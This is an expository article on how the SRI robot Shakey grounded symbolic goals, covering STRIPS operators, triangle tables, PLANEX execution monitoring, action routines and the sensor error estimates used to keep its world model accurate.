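# Grounding Symbolic Goals in Robots: Lessons from Shakey, Behavior-Based Robotics and Their Successors

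## What it takes to connect a symbolic goal to the world

A symbolic goal is a sentence in a formal language that a robot has to make true. Someone types an instruction, a program turns it into a logical formula, and another program looks for a series of actions after which the formula would be true. The best-known early robot to work this way is Shakey, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on from 1966 through 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's internal reports, which describe the machine down to its switches.

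Whether "box 2 blocks the door" is true depends on where the box is, which the robot's computer must infer from camera pictures, range readings and the state of a few touch switches. Shakey's computer received all of these by radio. Grounding a goal means connecting its symbols to sensing and action so that the robot's assessment of whether the goal is met follows the state of the world.

### From a sentence to a door

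Shakey carried out an instruction similar to "block the door with box 2". Four links connect such an instruction to the physical doorway, and any of them can fail while the others work. They run from sentence to formula, from formula to stored model, from model to sensor reading, and from sensor reading to the doorway itself.

A program first rewrites the English instruction as BLOCKED(door, room, box). BLOCKED is a predicate, a named property or relation that is true or false of things, and the words in brackets stand for those things. With a particular door, a particular room and box 2 filled in, it becomes a goal formula, the logical sentence that the robot is to make true. The formula includes a room, which the instruction doesn't mention, because a doorway has two sides and the translation has to settle which side the box goes on. The doorway in Shakey's task was five feet wide according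 to the stored map, but BLOCKED doesn't specify how much of that width the box must cover. SRI's working definition was that the box stood directly in front of the door, which a box could satisfy without keeping people out of the room.

The robot then has to find out whether the formula already holds by consulting its world model, the stored description of its surroundings. Shakey's model for its main experiments began as 170 logical statements about seven rooms and their contents, including the coordinates of each box in feet, which doors join which rooms, and which doorways are clear. A system's goal test is the procedure it uses to decide whether its goal holds. STRIPS, Shakey's planning program, used a proof as its goal test. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a search for a world model from which a theorem prover can derive the goal formula.

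Such a test compares sentences with other sentences. If the model contains the false statement that box 2 blocks the door, the proof still succeeds, and checking the logic will not expose the mistake. A true statement can also become false when the world changes. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) mentions that experiments with Shakey included a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. The robot did not perceive the move, but it might notice the result later if the change directly affected the subtask it was working on.

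Shakey could add statements to its model by using its camera. Given a rough position for a box, one of its vision programs took a picture, found the corners where the box met the floor, calculated their coordinates and entered them in the model. SRI left its boxes unmarked, so in a room whose contents counted as known, the program gave the box the name of the nearest object on record. If someone had swapped boxes 1 and 2, the program would have recorded the correct coordinates under the wrong names, and a formula about box 2 would have referred to box 1.

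The other route is to infer the result from the action. When the routine that pushed a box in front of a door finished, it assumed the push had worked and replaced the statement that the doorway was clear with BLOCKED. A vision routine could also add BLOCKED when it found an unexpected box in front of a door. The statement in the model had the same form whether it came from the camera or from the assumption.

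Some later planning research left this link out. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes an SRI planner that could replan when events departed from its plan. Wilkins assumed that information about the world would reach the planner already expressed as predicates. He wrote in the follow-up paper, *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985), that this assumption avoids the difficult problem of deriving those predicates from sensor information.

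The remaining link is between the reading and the door. Shakey's camera recorded only brightness, on a grid of at most 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of grey, and quite different scenes can produce similar patterns. One program checked whether the path ahead was clear by looking for changes in brightness on the floor. At steep camera angles it picked up the texture of the floor tiles and raised false alarms. SRI reduced such errors partly by arranging the rooms, so whatever reliability the link had was limited to rooms of that sort. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) mentions blocks painted so that the low-resolution camera could see their edges, and dark baseboards that the robot used to correct its estimate of its position.

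### Operators, planners and policies

To make a false formula true, a robot also needs some description of what its actions do. In STRIPS this description is an operator, and it consists of preconditions (what must hold before the action), a delete list (statements that the action makes false) and an add list (statements that it makes true). A simplified version of an operator for driving through door d from room r1 into room r2 fits on two lines:

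```
GOTHRU(d, r1, r2)  preconditions: INROOM(robot, r1), CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)
                   delete: INROOM(robot, r1)   add: INROOM(robot, r2)
```

Suppose the model contains INROOM(robot, R1) and CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2). The preconditions of GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) then hold, so the program can apply it. To update the model, the program deletes INROOM(robot, R1) and adds INROOM(robot, R2). Any statement that is on neither the delete list nor the add list stays unchanged, including the one about the door. Brachman and Levesque (2005) teach the same format with an example in which the robot pushes an object through the door. The lists must then update the object's room as well as the robot's, or the object would still be in the old room in the model.

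A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from the current model to one in which the goal formula holds. STRIPS worked largely backwards from the goal. When it could not prove the goal, it looked for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, then made that operator's preconditions its next goal.

At this point the robot has not moved. The planner has changed one list of sentences into another, and its forecast will be wrong if the wheels slip or somebody has shut the door. SRI therefore distinguished an operator, which is the planner's description of an action, from an action routine, which is the program that actually moves the robot. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) separates the external world from the robot's model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them. Munson concludes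 that a robot that cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Execution monitoring means checking, while a plan runs, whether the conditions for its remaining steps still hold. Kuipers and colleagues describe a "chasm" between planning for a physical robot and planning for a program that only has to print its plan.

A robot can also act without a planner by using a policy, a function that takes the current observations, sometimes with an instruction, and returns an action. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one on examples or rewards. A trained one is called a learned policy. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A policy does not need a goal test, because it can return a movement for every observation without computing whether the door is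 now blocked. In that case, someone or something else has to judge whether it is.

### Two questions about the symbol BLOCKED

People use the word "grounding" for two problems that are better treated separately. One is the engineering problem of making the goal test match the world reliably. An experimenter can measure this by placing the box in front of the door, beside it and across the room, changing the lighting, and counting how often the test agrees with a tape measure. The two kinds of error have different consequences. If the test passes while the doorway is open, the robot stops early and reports success. If it fails while the doorway is blocked, the robot keeps pushing a box that is already in place, or gives up on a task it has finished. An overall accuracy figure hides this difference, and it is weak evidence of how the test will perform in rooms unlike those in the trial.

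The philosophical question is whether BLOCKED means anything to the machine, or only to the people who read it. In Shakey's model, doors and rooms had system-generated labels such as d1 or r4450, and a separate NAME entry let a person type "halldoor" instead. A programmer could likewise change the predicate BLOCKED to P17 in every program and table, and the robot would still push the same boxes to the same doors, because what the English word conveys to a reader plays no part in its behavior. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this problem its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990.

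Being able to test whether a symbol applies is separate from understanding what it means. A thermostat reliably tests the temperature of a room, but hardly anyone would say that it understands "warm". A person in a dark corridor can understand "the door is blocked" and still be wrong about whether it is. The two abilities are related, because Harnad's proposal for giving symbols meaning also relies on the senses. But a robot that has left a door open and reported it blocked probably needs a better look at the doorway rather than a theory of meaning.

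### Three ways for a machine to have a goal

Shakey had the goal of blocking a door in an unusually literal sense, because the goal was stored as a formula. An engineer could print the formula, replace it, or give it to a different planner that used the same predicates. If the robot did the wrong thing, the engineer could check separately whether the formula was wrong, the model was wrong, or the push had failed.

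A designer can instead build a goal into a machine's reactions and leave no statement of it in memory. For example, a robot could block doorways by following a few fixed rules: if nothing is touching the bumper, drive toward the nearest box; if a box is touching it, push toward the doorway; if the box is up against the door frame, stop. An onlooker would say the robot is trying to block doors, and the designer would describe it the same way in design notes, though no sentence about doors exists anywhere in the machine. According to Brooks, one of the realizations that reshaped robotics in the 1980s was that an observer can legitimately speak of an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent handles no symbolic data structures while it runs. Brooks cites Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who used a formal account of meaning to design their agents and then compiled it away, so that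 the finished agent consisted of logic circuits and a little timing circuitry. This approach limits flexibility, since a goal that the designer did not provide for requires a new design.

One machine can have both kinds of goal. Shakey's planner worked on goal formulas, but whatever the formula, the vehicle stopped by reflex when a touch whisker hit an obstacle, unless a program had switched the reflex off.

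Training can produce a goal that nobody has written down in either form. Engineers give a learned policy many recordings of boxes going in front of doors, or reward it whenever a door ends up blocked, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters until its behavior scores well. Over some range of rooms, the robot then tends to put a box in front of the door. Engineers can read a stored formula and turn straight to the sensors, but any statement of a trained policy's goal is a hypothesis about its behavior, which they have to test by varying the rooms. If box 2 was the only red box in every training example, a policy that fetches box 2 and one that fetches anything red will behave alike until somebody paints another box red. Adding a written instruction does not remove the doubt, because the instruction is another input, and engineers have to measure how it affects the robot's movements.

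These approaches came in roughly that order. SRI finished a first complete version of Shakey in 1969 and a much more capable one in 1971, and the project ended in 1972. By Brooks's account, a number of researchers began looking around 1984 for ways to organize intelligence so that it could react to a changing world, and their search led to the reactive systems of the mid-1980s. Brooks's papers from 1986 to 1991 argued for behavior-based robots, which run parallel processes from sensor to action without a central world model or planner. Harnad's paper on symbol grounding appeared in 1990. In 1994, Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* brought back the explicit goal. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of condition-action rules with the goal condition at the top, and the robot continuously checks the conditions against both its sensors and its stored model. Much of today's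 work is on learned policies, which often take goals in ordinary language and acquire perception through training.

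## How Shakey turned a command into a plan and followed it

In 1971 SRI was preparing a test in which Shakey would start in one room, drive through a second into a third, and push a box in front of a doorway there. Before the trials, Raphael, Duda and colleagues described the run step by step in *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, SRI's final report for that year. Nilsson reprints the account and notes that SRI later carried out and filmed the experiments. The account therefore gives the behavior SRI expected, with no count of attempts or failures, but it describes very precisely how the programs work.

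### The command and the model

A person types "Use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK" at a teletype. ENGROB, an English-language program that L. Stephen Coles described in 1969, converts the sentence into the goal formula BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2).

The names are abbreviations. RCLK is the room with a clock on the wall, RPDP is the room with the PDP-10 computer, and DPDPCLK is the door between them. Shakey starts in RUNI, whose only door leads to RMYS, the "mystery room". RMYS also has a door to RCLK. The person types the same names that appear in the model, so ENGROB doesn't have to work out which box or door the person means.

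About a dozen of the model's 170 statements matter for this task. They record that Shakey is in RUNI, that BOX2 is in RCLK and can be pushed, and which rooms the doors join. Each doorway also has two UNBLOCKED statements, one for each side, because a box can block the door in either room. RMYS is the only room whose contents the model lists as unknown.

STRIPS, the planning program, had eight operators for these experiments. The last step of the task uses BLOCK:

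```
BLOCK(door, room, box)
  preconditions: INROOM(robot, room), INROOM(box, room), PUSHABLE(box),
                 UNBLOCKED(door, room), and the door joins this room to another
  delete:        UNBLOCKED(door, room), AT(robot, ...), AT(box, ...),
                 NEXTTO(robot, ...), NEXTTO(box, ...), NEXTTO(..., box)
  add:           BLOCKED(door, room, box), NEXTTO(robot, box)
```

The dots stand for any value, so the operator removes the old coordinates of the robot and the box without adding new ones. While STRIPS is planning, its forecast of the state after the push therefore contains no coordinates for BOX2, only the statement that it blocks the door.

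The operator for going through a door is stricter than the simplified GOTHRU given earlier. The robot has to be beside the door first, and the doorway has to be clear on both sides:

```
GOTHRUDR(door, room1, room2)
  preconditions: NEXTTO(robot, door), INROOM(robot, room1),
                 JOINSROOMS(door, room1, room2),
                 UNBLOCKED(door, room1), UNBLOCKED(door, room2)
  delete:        AT(robot, ...), NEXTTO(robot, ...), INROOM(robot, ...)
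  add:           INROOM(robot, room2), NEXTTO(robot, door)
```

A third operator, GOTO2, takes the robot to an object or a door in the room where it already is.

### How STRIPS found the five steps

STRIPS starts by testing whether the goal is already true. It gives a theorem prover the model and the negation of the goal, and the prover looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the goal follows from the model and no plan is needed. In a 1970 design note, written before the program was finished, Fikes and Nilsson set a fixed limit on the prover's effort for this test. A failed test therefore shows only that the prover found no proof within that limit.

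Camera pictures affect the result of this test only indirectly, when a vision or movement routine has used one to change the model.

STRIPS also uses an unfinished proof to choose its next step. The negation of BLOCK's preconditions for this task is that at least one of them is false: either the robot is not in RCLK, or BOX2 is not in RCLK, or BOX2 is not pushable, and so on. The prover removes every alternative that contradicts the model. BOX2 is in RCLK and is pushable, so the only alternative left is that the robot is not in RCLK. Fikes and Nilsson call such a remainder the difference between the model and the goal. STRIPS then looks for an operator whose add list would contradict the remainder and let the proof continue.

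Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reduce the search to a loop. After a failed proof, the preconditions of the chosen operator become the new goal. After a successful one, STRIPS applies the operator that was waiting for those preconditions, which produces a new model, and goes back to the earlier goal. Worked through by hand on the blocking task, the loop goes like this:

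1. The model does not contain BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2). Only BLOCK adds a statement of that form, so STRIPS selects BLOCK(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2).
2. Its preconditions hold except that the robot is not in RCLK. GOTHRUDR can add that, with RCLK as the second room and the door and first room still open.
3. Four doors lead into RCLK, so the search branches. On the branch that uses DMYSCLK, the door from the mystery room, the robot has to be in RMYS and beside that door.
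4. GOTO2(DMYSCLK) would bring it to the door, but only from a room that the door opens into. To get into RMYS, STRIPS selects GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS,RUNI,RMYS).
5. That step requires the robot to be beside DUNIMYS. GOTO2(DUNIMYS) adds this, and the initial model already satisfies its preconditions.

STRIPS can now apply the operators in the opposite order, each to the model that the previous one produced. The resulting plan is:

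```
GOTO2(DUNIMYS)
GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS, RUNI, RMYS)
GOTO2(DMYSCLK)
GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK, RMYS, RCLK)
BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)
```

The planner can use only the connections between actions and effects that somebody has written into the operators. Another operator, PUSH, moves a box to given coordinates, and with the right coordinates it would put BOX2 in the same place. But the add list of PUSH contains the new coordinates and no BLOCKED statement, so STRIPS would not consider it for blocking the door. Likewise, the model lists boxes 1 and 2 as pushable but not BOX0. None of the eight operators can add a statement that a box is pushable, so a command to block the door with BOX0 would produce no plan, however light the box was.

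To reduce the work caused by the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what does not change, Fikes and Nilsson did not use the theorem prover to predict the effects of actions. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the prover handled everything, including these effects, so Green had to supply extra axioms for what each action leaves alone, for example that a box stays where it is when the robot drives somewhere else. The system might have to prove this again after every move in a plan. STRIPS avoids most of this work by convention, since every statement stays in the model unless the delete list removes it. However, if the programmer forgets to list an effect, the prediction omits it.

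### A table of what each step needs

If something goes wrong at the third step of a five-step plan, a bare list of the steps doesn't show what the third step was for or whether the remaining ones can still work. STRIPS already had this information because it had proved the preconditions of every step, and it could record the statements each proof used. SRI stored the record in what it called a triangle table, a format that John Munson suggested.

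As an example, the table below covers the last three steps of the blocking plan, assuming Shakey is already in the mystery room. Each row lists the statements that one step needs, and the columns show where those statements come from.

| Needed for | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GOTO2(DMYSCLK) | INROOM(ROBOT,RMYS); JOINSROOMS(DMYSCLK,RMYS,RCLK); UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RMYS) | | | |
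| 2. GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK,RMYS,RCLK) | the same three, and UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RCLK) | NEXTTO(ROBOT,DMYSCLK) | | |
| 3. BLOCK(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) | INROOM(BOX2,RCLK); PUSHABLE(BOX2); UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK); JOINSROOMS(DPDPCLK,RCLK,RPDP) | none | INROOM(ROBOT,RCLK) | |
| 4. The goal | none | none | none | BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) |

SRI's full tables also include effects that no later step uses. For instance, BLOCK leaves the robot next to BOX2, but the goal doesn't require that. STRIPS marks the statements used in its proofs, and only those count during execution. If Shakey rolled away from the box after the push, the plan would still succeed.

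The kernel of a step is the set of statements in the table that must be true for the plan to work from that step onward. It contains everything that this step and the later steps need, except what those steps will supply themselves. The kernel for step *i* is the rectangle that has row *i* as its top edge and includes the bottom left corner of the table. For step 2, this is rows 2 to 4 in the first two columns of statements.

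Kernel 3 shows why this is enough. It contains exactly the preconditions of BLOCK: Shakey and BOX2 are in RCLK, the box is pushable, the door leads out of that room, and the doorway is clear. If BLOCK then has its listed effects, the goal is true. The same reasoning works from any earlier row, because each step adds the missing column for the next one. As Fikes (1971) states in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, this depends on the actions having the effects that their descriptions list.

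A kernel also includes conditions that later steps need. Kernel 2 belongs to the step in which Shakey drives through the doorway DMYSCLK, but it includes the statement that a different doorway, DPDPCLK, is clear on the RCLK side. If the model no longer contains that statement, Shakey will be unable to carry out the final step even if it drives through DMYSCLK perfectly. The executor can detect the problem before Shakey sets off, provided the model has been updated to reflect the change.

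### PLANEX and the highest true kernel

PLANEX, the program that supervised execution, looked for the highest-numbered kernel that it could prove from the current model and ran that kernel's action routine. When the routine ended, PLANEX searched the table again. If the last row was true, it stopped and reported success.

With Shakey in the mystery room, kernel 4 fails because the model doesn't contain the BLOCKED statement. Kernel 3 fails because the robot is not in RCLK, and kernel 2 fails because it is not beside the door. Kernel 1 is true, so PLANEX runs GOTO2(DMYSCLK). If that succeeds, kernel 2 becomes the highest true kernel, and Shakey goes through the door. When nothing goes wrong, PLANEX executes the steps of the plan in order.

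The same rule handles both failure and luck. If GOTO2 stops short of the door, kernel 1 may still be the highest true kernel, and PLANEX runs the same step again. If someone carries Shakey into RCLK and the model records the new location, kernel 3 becomes true and PLANEX goes straight to BLOCK. The rule can also make up for some bad planning. STRIPS occasionally produced a detour in which one step exactly undid another, and PLANEX, searching backwards from the goal, would skip both.

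PLANEX tested the table cell by cell. Checking every kernel separately would have been slow, because each statement needed a call to the theorem prover and many statements appeared in several kernels. When a cell failed, PLANEX dropped every kernel that included it, and it did not test any cell twice in the same search. Fikes and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that no other order of testing that always finds the highest true kernel would need fewer checks on average.

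PLANEX searched the table only between actions. During an action, the routine moving the robot had to do any checking. By contrast, Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs of the 1990s test their conditions continuously.

### The unexpected box

In SRI's scenario, the first two steps go as planned and Shakey enters the mystery room. The experimenters have meanwhile put a box that is not in the model in front of DMYSCLK, the door Shakey is about to use. Because the room's contents count as unknown, the movement routine takes a picture before driving on and finds the way obstructed. A second vision routine locates the object, names it BOX3 and enters it in the model, along with BLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RMYS,BOX3). It also assumes, "perhaps optimistically", as Raphael and colleagues put it, that BOX3 is pushable. The movement routine then ends and returns control to PLANEX.

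A plan tied to particular doors would now be useless. STRIPS, however, had stored a general version of it, in which parameters stand for most of the names:

```
GOTO2(door1)
GOTHRUDR(door1, roomA, roomB)
GOTO2(door2)
GOTHRUDR(door2, roomB, roomC)
BLOCK(door3, roomC, box)
```

Before execution, STRIPS filled in the three names in the goal, so door3 became DPDPCLK, roomC became RCLK and the box became BOX2. It left the two rooms and two doors on the way there unspecified. When PLANEX tested a kernel, it could choose any values for these parameters that made the kernel's statements true.

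Shakey is now in RMYS, the mystery room, and can continue from the third step only if a clear door leads directly from there to RCLK. The only such door is blocked by BOX3. Because the preconditions test for UNBLOCKED, the old statement that the door is clear on that side has to be removed from the model when the BLOCKED statement is added. But the kernel for the whole plan is true if roomA is now RMYS, so PLANEX sets roomB to RPDP, the computer room, and starts again from the first step. Shakey drives to DMYSPDP, the door between the two rooms, and goes through it. It then crosses the computer room to DPDPCLK and goes through that door into RCLK. The final step is still to push BOX2 in front of DPDPCLK.

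Shakey thus enters RCLK through the door it has to block. This causes no trouble because the robot is already inside when it pushes BOX2 into place. It makes the push in two legs to get around BOX1. The model also allows a route through a third room, the one with the ramp, and the kernel rule gives neither route priority.

Here PLANEX has found other rooms and doors that fit the stored plan's sequence of two doors and then a push, rather than making a new plan. It could not have pushed BOX3 aside, although the model lists the box as pushable, because the stored plan has no step for clearing a doorway.

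STRIPS also uses the proofs to generalize the plan. It first replaces every constant in the table with a new parameter, even where the same constant occurs twice. It then repeats the original proofs with these parameters, merging two parameters only where a proof requires them to be the same. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot goes from room R1 to room R2 and pushes a box back into R1. The proofs require the robot and the box to be together in the second room, but they don't require the robot to return to where it started, so the generalized plan can deliver the box to a third room.

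Generalizing also introduced an error. If a plan pushed one box to one place and then another box to another place, replacing the names with parameters meant that STRIPS could use the same box for both pushes. Its model would then place that box in two locations at once, and a theorem prover would accept a goal that called for this because both statements were in the model. SRI fixed the error by attaching a condition to the statement of the first box's location, so that it stays in the model after the second push only if the two boxes are different.

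### When PLANEX called the planner again

If no kernel is true under any choice of parameters, PLANEX returns control to STRIPS. Fikes describes how the first version did this in an anticipated run where Shakey has to push three boxes together. Shakey's model has B1 in the wrong place, when B1 is already next to B2. The model also omits an obstacle, B5, and lists as open a closed door on the way to B3, which is in the next room.

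Shakey heads for the recorded position of B1 and bumps into B5. The routine adds B5 to the model and ends, and PLANEX runs the same step again, with a route around the obstacle. Shakey reaches the recorded position and touches nothing, so the routine takes a picture and corrects the location of B1. PLANEX can now prove that B1 is next to B2, so it skips the push that would have brought them together and sends the robot toward the next room. The movement routine then detects that the door is closed and changes the model, so no kernel is true any longer.

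PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal. Reaching any one is enough, since the rest of the original plan works from there. In the example, STRIPS finds a detour through a third room that takes Shakey to B3 and brings the box back to the first room. Shakey then carries out the last step of the old plan and pushes B3 against B2. In many cases, one or two new steps would make part of the old plan usable again.

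Fikes and colleagues rejected the simpler design of making a completely new plan after every action because it would have taken too much computation. Their timings show why. They ran five problems on the planner, using a model of about 160 statements. A four-step plan took 3 minutes 5 seconds, including one minute to make the generalized version. A seven-step plan took 14 minutes 9 seconds.

Stored plans cut some of these times, because STRIPS could use all or part of a plan as a single operator. SRI's second task for Shakey was meant to show this on the robot. The command was to clear BOX3 away from the door DMYSCLK on the mystery-room side, so Shakey had to travel from room RCLK back to room RMYS. STRIPS took the first four steps of the blocking plan, which move a robot through two doors, and added an UNBLOCK step. The door DPDPCLK was now blocked, so PLANEX filled in the doors of the ramp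 room instead.

With stored plans, the planning time for one problem fell from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, and the new plan was one step shorter. The time for another problem fell only from 7 minutes 3 seconds to 6 minutes 34 seconds. STRIPS could not solve the hardest problem, which took eleven steps, until it could combine two earlier plans, and then it needed 9 minutes 13 seconds. Fikes and colleagues timed only the planning, and some of the operators, such as the one for opening doors, described actions that Shakey could not perform.

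## How Shakey used its sensors to keep its world model accurate

PLANEX relied on an accurate world model to supervise a plan. In the first version of Shakey, the executive program turned a plan directly into subroutine calls and checked nothing between them. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) reports that a long plan had virtually no chance of succeeding, because the slightest error could ruin the rest of the run. That version also had two descriptions of the same rooms, a grid map for finding routes and a set of logical statements for planning, and keeping track of where they disagreed soon became unmanageable. The 1971 version had a single model, and the programs that moved the robot or took pictures had to keep it up to date.

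### From BLOCK to the motors

Each operator that STRIPS used in the blocking plan has an action routine of the same name. SRI called these routines intermediate-level actions. They call one another and also call low-level actions such as ROLL and TURN, the simplest commands that a program could give the vehicle. For the last step of the blocking plan, the calls run as follows:

1. BLOCK calls PUSH to move the box to a place in front of the door.
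2. PUSH plans a path for the box around known obstacles and calls PUSH2 for each straight leg. It prefers the path with the fewest legs, even if another is shorter.
3. PUSH2 drives the robot behind the box, rolls forward until a front touch whisker meets it, and calls PUSH1.
4. PUSH1 calls ROLL, which moves the robot forward by a given number of feet.

A roll can end early in three ways. A whisker may touch an obstacle, the front bar may lose contact with the box it is pushing, or the bar may press hard against something immovable. In the last case, the robot backs away 6 inches by a reflex that programs cannot switch off. After the roll, ROLL updates the model with the robot's new position and the state of its touch switches.

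Shakey moved slowly, so a program could continue with other work after ordering a movement. If the program then requested the robot's position, the function that read the model waited until the movement had ended. This kept programs from using a position that was about to change, but it didn't guarantee that the robot had reached its destination, because a movement also ended if a box stopped the robot partway.

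### A push, row by row

SRI wrote the intermediate-level actions as Markov tables, so called because they resemble Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of rules. Each row has a label, a condition, some actions and the label of the row to go to next. The interpreter tests the conditions from the top until it finds a true one, carries out that row's actions and jumps to the row named at the end. Nilsson reprints the code for PUSH1, which looks like this in plain words:

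| Row | Condition | Actions | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always true | Calculate the target, a given distance beyond the box in the direction the robot faces | 20 |
| 20 | The box is close enough to the target | None | CLEANUP |
| 25 | The box's position is too uncertain | None | C1 |
| 30 | The box is past the target | None | CLEANUP |
| 40 | The pushbar has come on hard | Record the box's position, allowing for the robot's 6-inch retreat | CLEANUP |
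| 50 | The front whisker is touching the box | Roll the remaining distance, record the box's new position, delete statements about what the box is next to | 20 |
| CLEANUP | This run has not yet recorded the box's position | Record it | C1 |
| C1 | A front whisker is still touching something | Back away | C2 |
| C2 | Always true | Delete statements about what the robot is next to | Return |

Suppose the box has to move 5 feet and the tolerance is 1 foot, the default. Row 10 sets the target. The condition in row 20 is the goal of the push, and it is false because the box has not moved. Rows 25 to 40 cover cases where pushing would be useless, and none of them applies. The condition in row 50 is true because PUSH2 has already brought the whisker against the box. Before the robot rolls, this row switches off the reflex that would hold it still while a whisker is touching something. The row leaves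 on the reflex that stops the robot if the box slips off the pushbar.

After the roll, scanning restarts at row 20, the goal condition. If the box has moved 4.5 feet, it is within the tolerance and the push is finished. If it has moved only 2 feet and is still against the whisker, the scan reaches row 50 again and the robot rolls the other 3 feet. If the box has hit a wall, the push ends at row 40. If it has slipped away, the push ends either at row 25 or because the whisker no longer touches anything. The programmer doesn't have to predict how each roll will end, because the conditions distinguish the possible results afterwards.

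The interpreter could repeat a row forever if the row's action kept failing, so it counted how many times it found each row's condition true. By default, it carried out the row's actions the first three times. The fourth time, it left the table and returned to the calling routine. Programmers could set a different limit for any row.

Counting repetitions is a crude way to detect a lack of progress, because three 2-foot rolls toward a target 8 feet away would reach the limit just as three rolls against an obstacle would. SRI's designers considered a monitoring program that could use the complete state of the system to check whether the robot was getting closer to its goal. They chose the counter because it was simple and often worked, but acknowledged that it might measure progress very poorly.

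### Why the routines returned no error messages

PUSH1 returns the same way whether the box is in place, has slipped off or is stuck against a wall. The calling routine has to check the model to determine which happened. Nilsson reprints the reasoning for this design from an April 1971 report. Most errors happen in low-level routines, which lack the information to correct them. ROLL can detect that a whisker has touched a box, but not whether the robot was trying to reach that box or get past it. If ROLL returned an error code, every routine above it would have to handle that code, along with the codes from all the other routines below.

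Each routine records its findings in the model and ends, and its caller then tests whether the conditions for the next step hold. For example, when ROLL2, the basic routine for rolling across open floor, hits something, it adds the statement JUSTBUMPED(ROBOT,T) to the model and backs away. The routine in charge of the straight trip can then have the camera locate the object, and NAVTO, which plans routes within a room, can go around it. Raphael points out that an error corrected by a lower routine would never reach PLANEX.

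The design had drawbacks. After a routine calculated that it had finished its job, its caller might repeat the calculation, which SRI accepted as a minor inefficiency. A more serious problem arose when a routine failed without changing the model. Its caller would find the same conditions true as before and call the routine again, so the tables needed a limit on repetitions. Because every routine returned in the same way, the caller also couldn't tell why one had failed unless the routine had recorded the reason in the model. And since all the routines relied on the same model, one wrong entry could mislead every routine that read it.

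CLEARPATH, the vision program that checked the way ahead, was one of a few exceptions to the rule because it returned its answer directly as clear, unknown or blocked.

### How far off the robot might be

At the start of the blocking task, the model records Shakey's position as AT(ROBOT,7,5), meaning 7 feet along one axis of the map and 5 along the other. A second statement, DAT(ROBOT,0.1,0.1), gives the probable error, a tenth of a foot in each direction. The robot's heading has a similar pair of statements, THETA and DTHETA, and so do the camera's angles. The boxes also have AT and DAT statements.

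Every movement increases DAT, the estimated error in the robot's recorded position, AT. Before a routine uses the position, it compares DAT with the error it can tolerate. If DAT is too large, a vision program takes a picture of a landmark, such as a corner or the edge of a doorway, corrects AT, and resets DAT to the error expected after a fresh picture. In *Research and Applications*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues expected such corrections during the blocking experiments.

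Suppose the robot's position error is 0.3 feet after a picture and grows by 5% of the distance traveled. With a tolerance of 1 foot, the robot can travel (1 − 0.3) / 0.05 = 14 feet before it needs another picture. These numbers are invented, and 5% could be optimistic, because SRI's figures for landmark pictures show that a picture fixed the robot's heading only to within 5 degrees. A robot that sets off 5 degrees wrong and drives straight for 14 feet ends up about 1.2 feet to one side, which is more than the tolerance. SRI planned a separate routine, PICTHETA, to correct the heading before long trips, but in the 1971 system PICTHETA just called the general landmark routine.

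DAT also grows according to a rule based on the robot's own movements, so it may not reflect what actually happened. If someone shoved the vehicle 3 feet sideways while it was standing still, AT and DAT would stay the same, and the estimate would give no reason to take a picture.

PUSH1 takes no picture, so it calculates the pushed box's position from the robot's estimated position. PUSH2 can take a new picture of a landmark or the box if either the robot's or the box's position has become too uncertain. The predicates BLOCKED, INROOM and NEXTTO, however, have no matching error statements, so a theorem prover can use BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) in a proof no matter how uncertain the coordinates of BOX2 have become.

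### Vision programs that started from the model

The first Shakey analyzed whole scenes without using what its model already contained, then added the results to the model. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, expected the role of vision to change as the model became more complete, from exploring an unknown world to giving feedback about a known one. The 1971 system accordingly had a set of small vision programs, each of which answered one question and needed some of the answer in advance.

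PICLOC finds the robot's position. It selects a landmark from the model that should be visible from the robot's estimated position and points the camera at it. It then traces the dark baseboard in the picture and fits straight lines to it. For a doorway, it looks for the end of a baseboard segment near the center of the picture and checks that the gap beyond is wide enough to be a passage. For most corners, it uses the point where two lines meet. One known point and one known line on the floor are enough to calculate the robot's position and heading. PICLOC therefore needs a correct map of the landmarks and a position estimate accurate enough to aim the camera.

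In one trial the robot stood about 7.5 feet from a wall with four landmarks, and the program worked "very reliably" on scenes that clear. Its stated accuracy was 5 to 10% of the distance to the landmark, so a landmark 6 feet away would give an error of 0.3 to 0.6 feet. Beyond 10 feet, the error could exceed 1 foot, so a new picture might not be enough for a routine with a 1-foot tolerance. Sighting a second landmark could reduce the error.

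SRI blamed the mechanism that turned and tilted the camera. A small error in tilt changes the calculated distance to a point on the floor, and the effect is larger for points farther away. The camera's pivot was about 4.1 feet above the floor, so a point on the floor 30 degrees below the horizontal was about 7.1 feet away. In the initial model, the probable error in the tilt was 0.7 degrees, which changes that distance by about 0.2 feet. At 15 feet, the same error changes the distance by about 0.7 feet.

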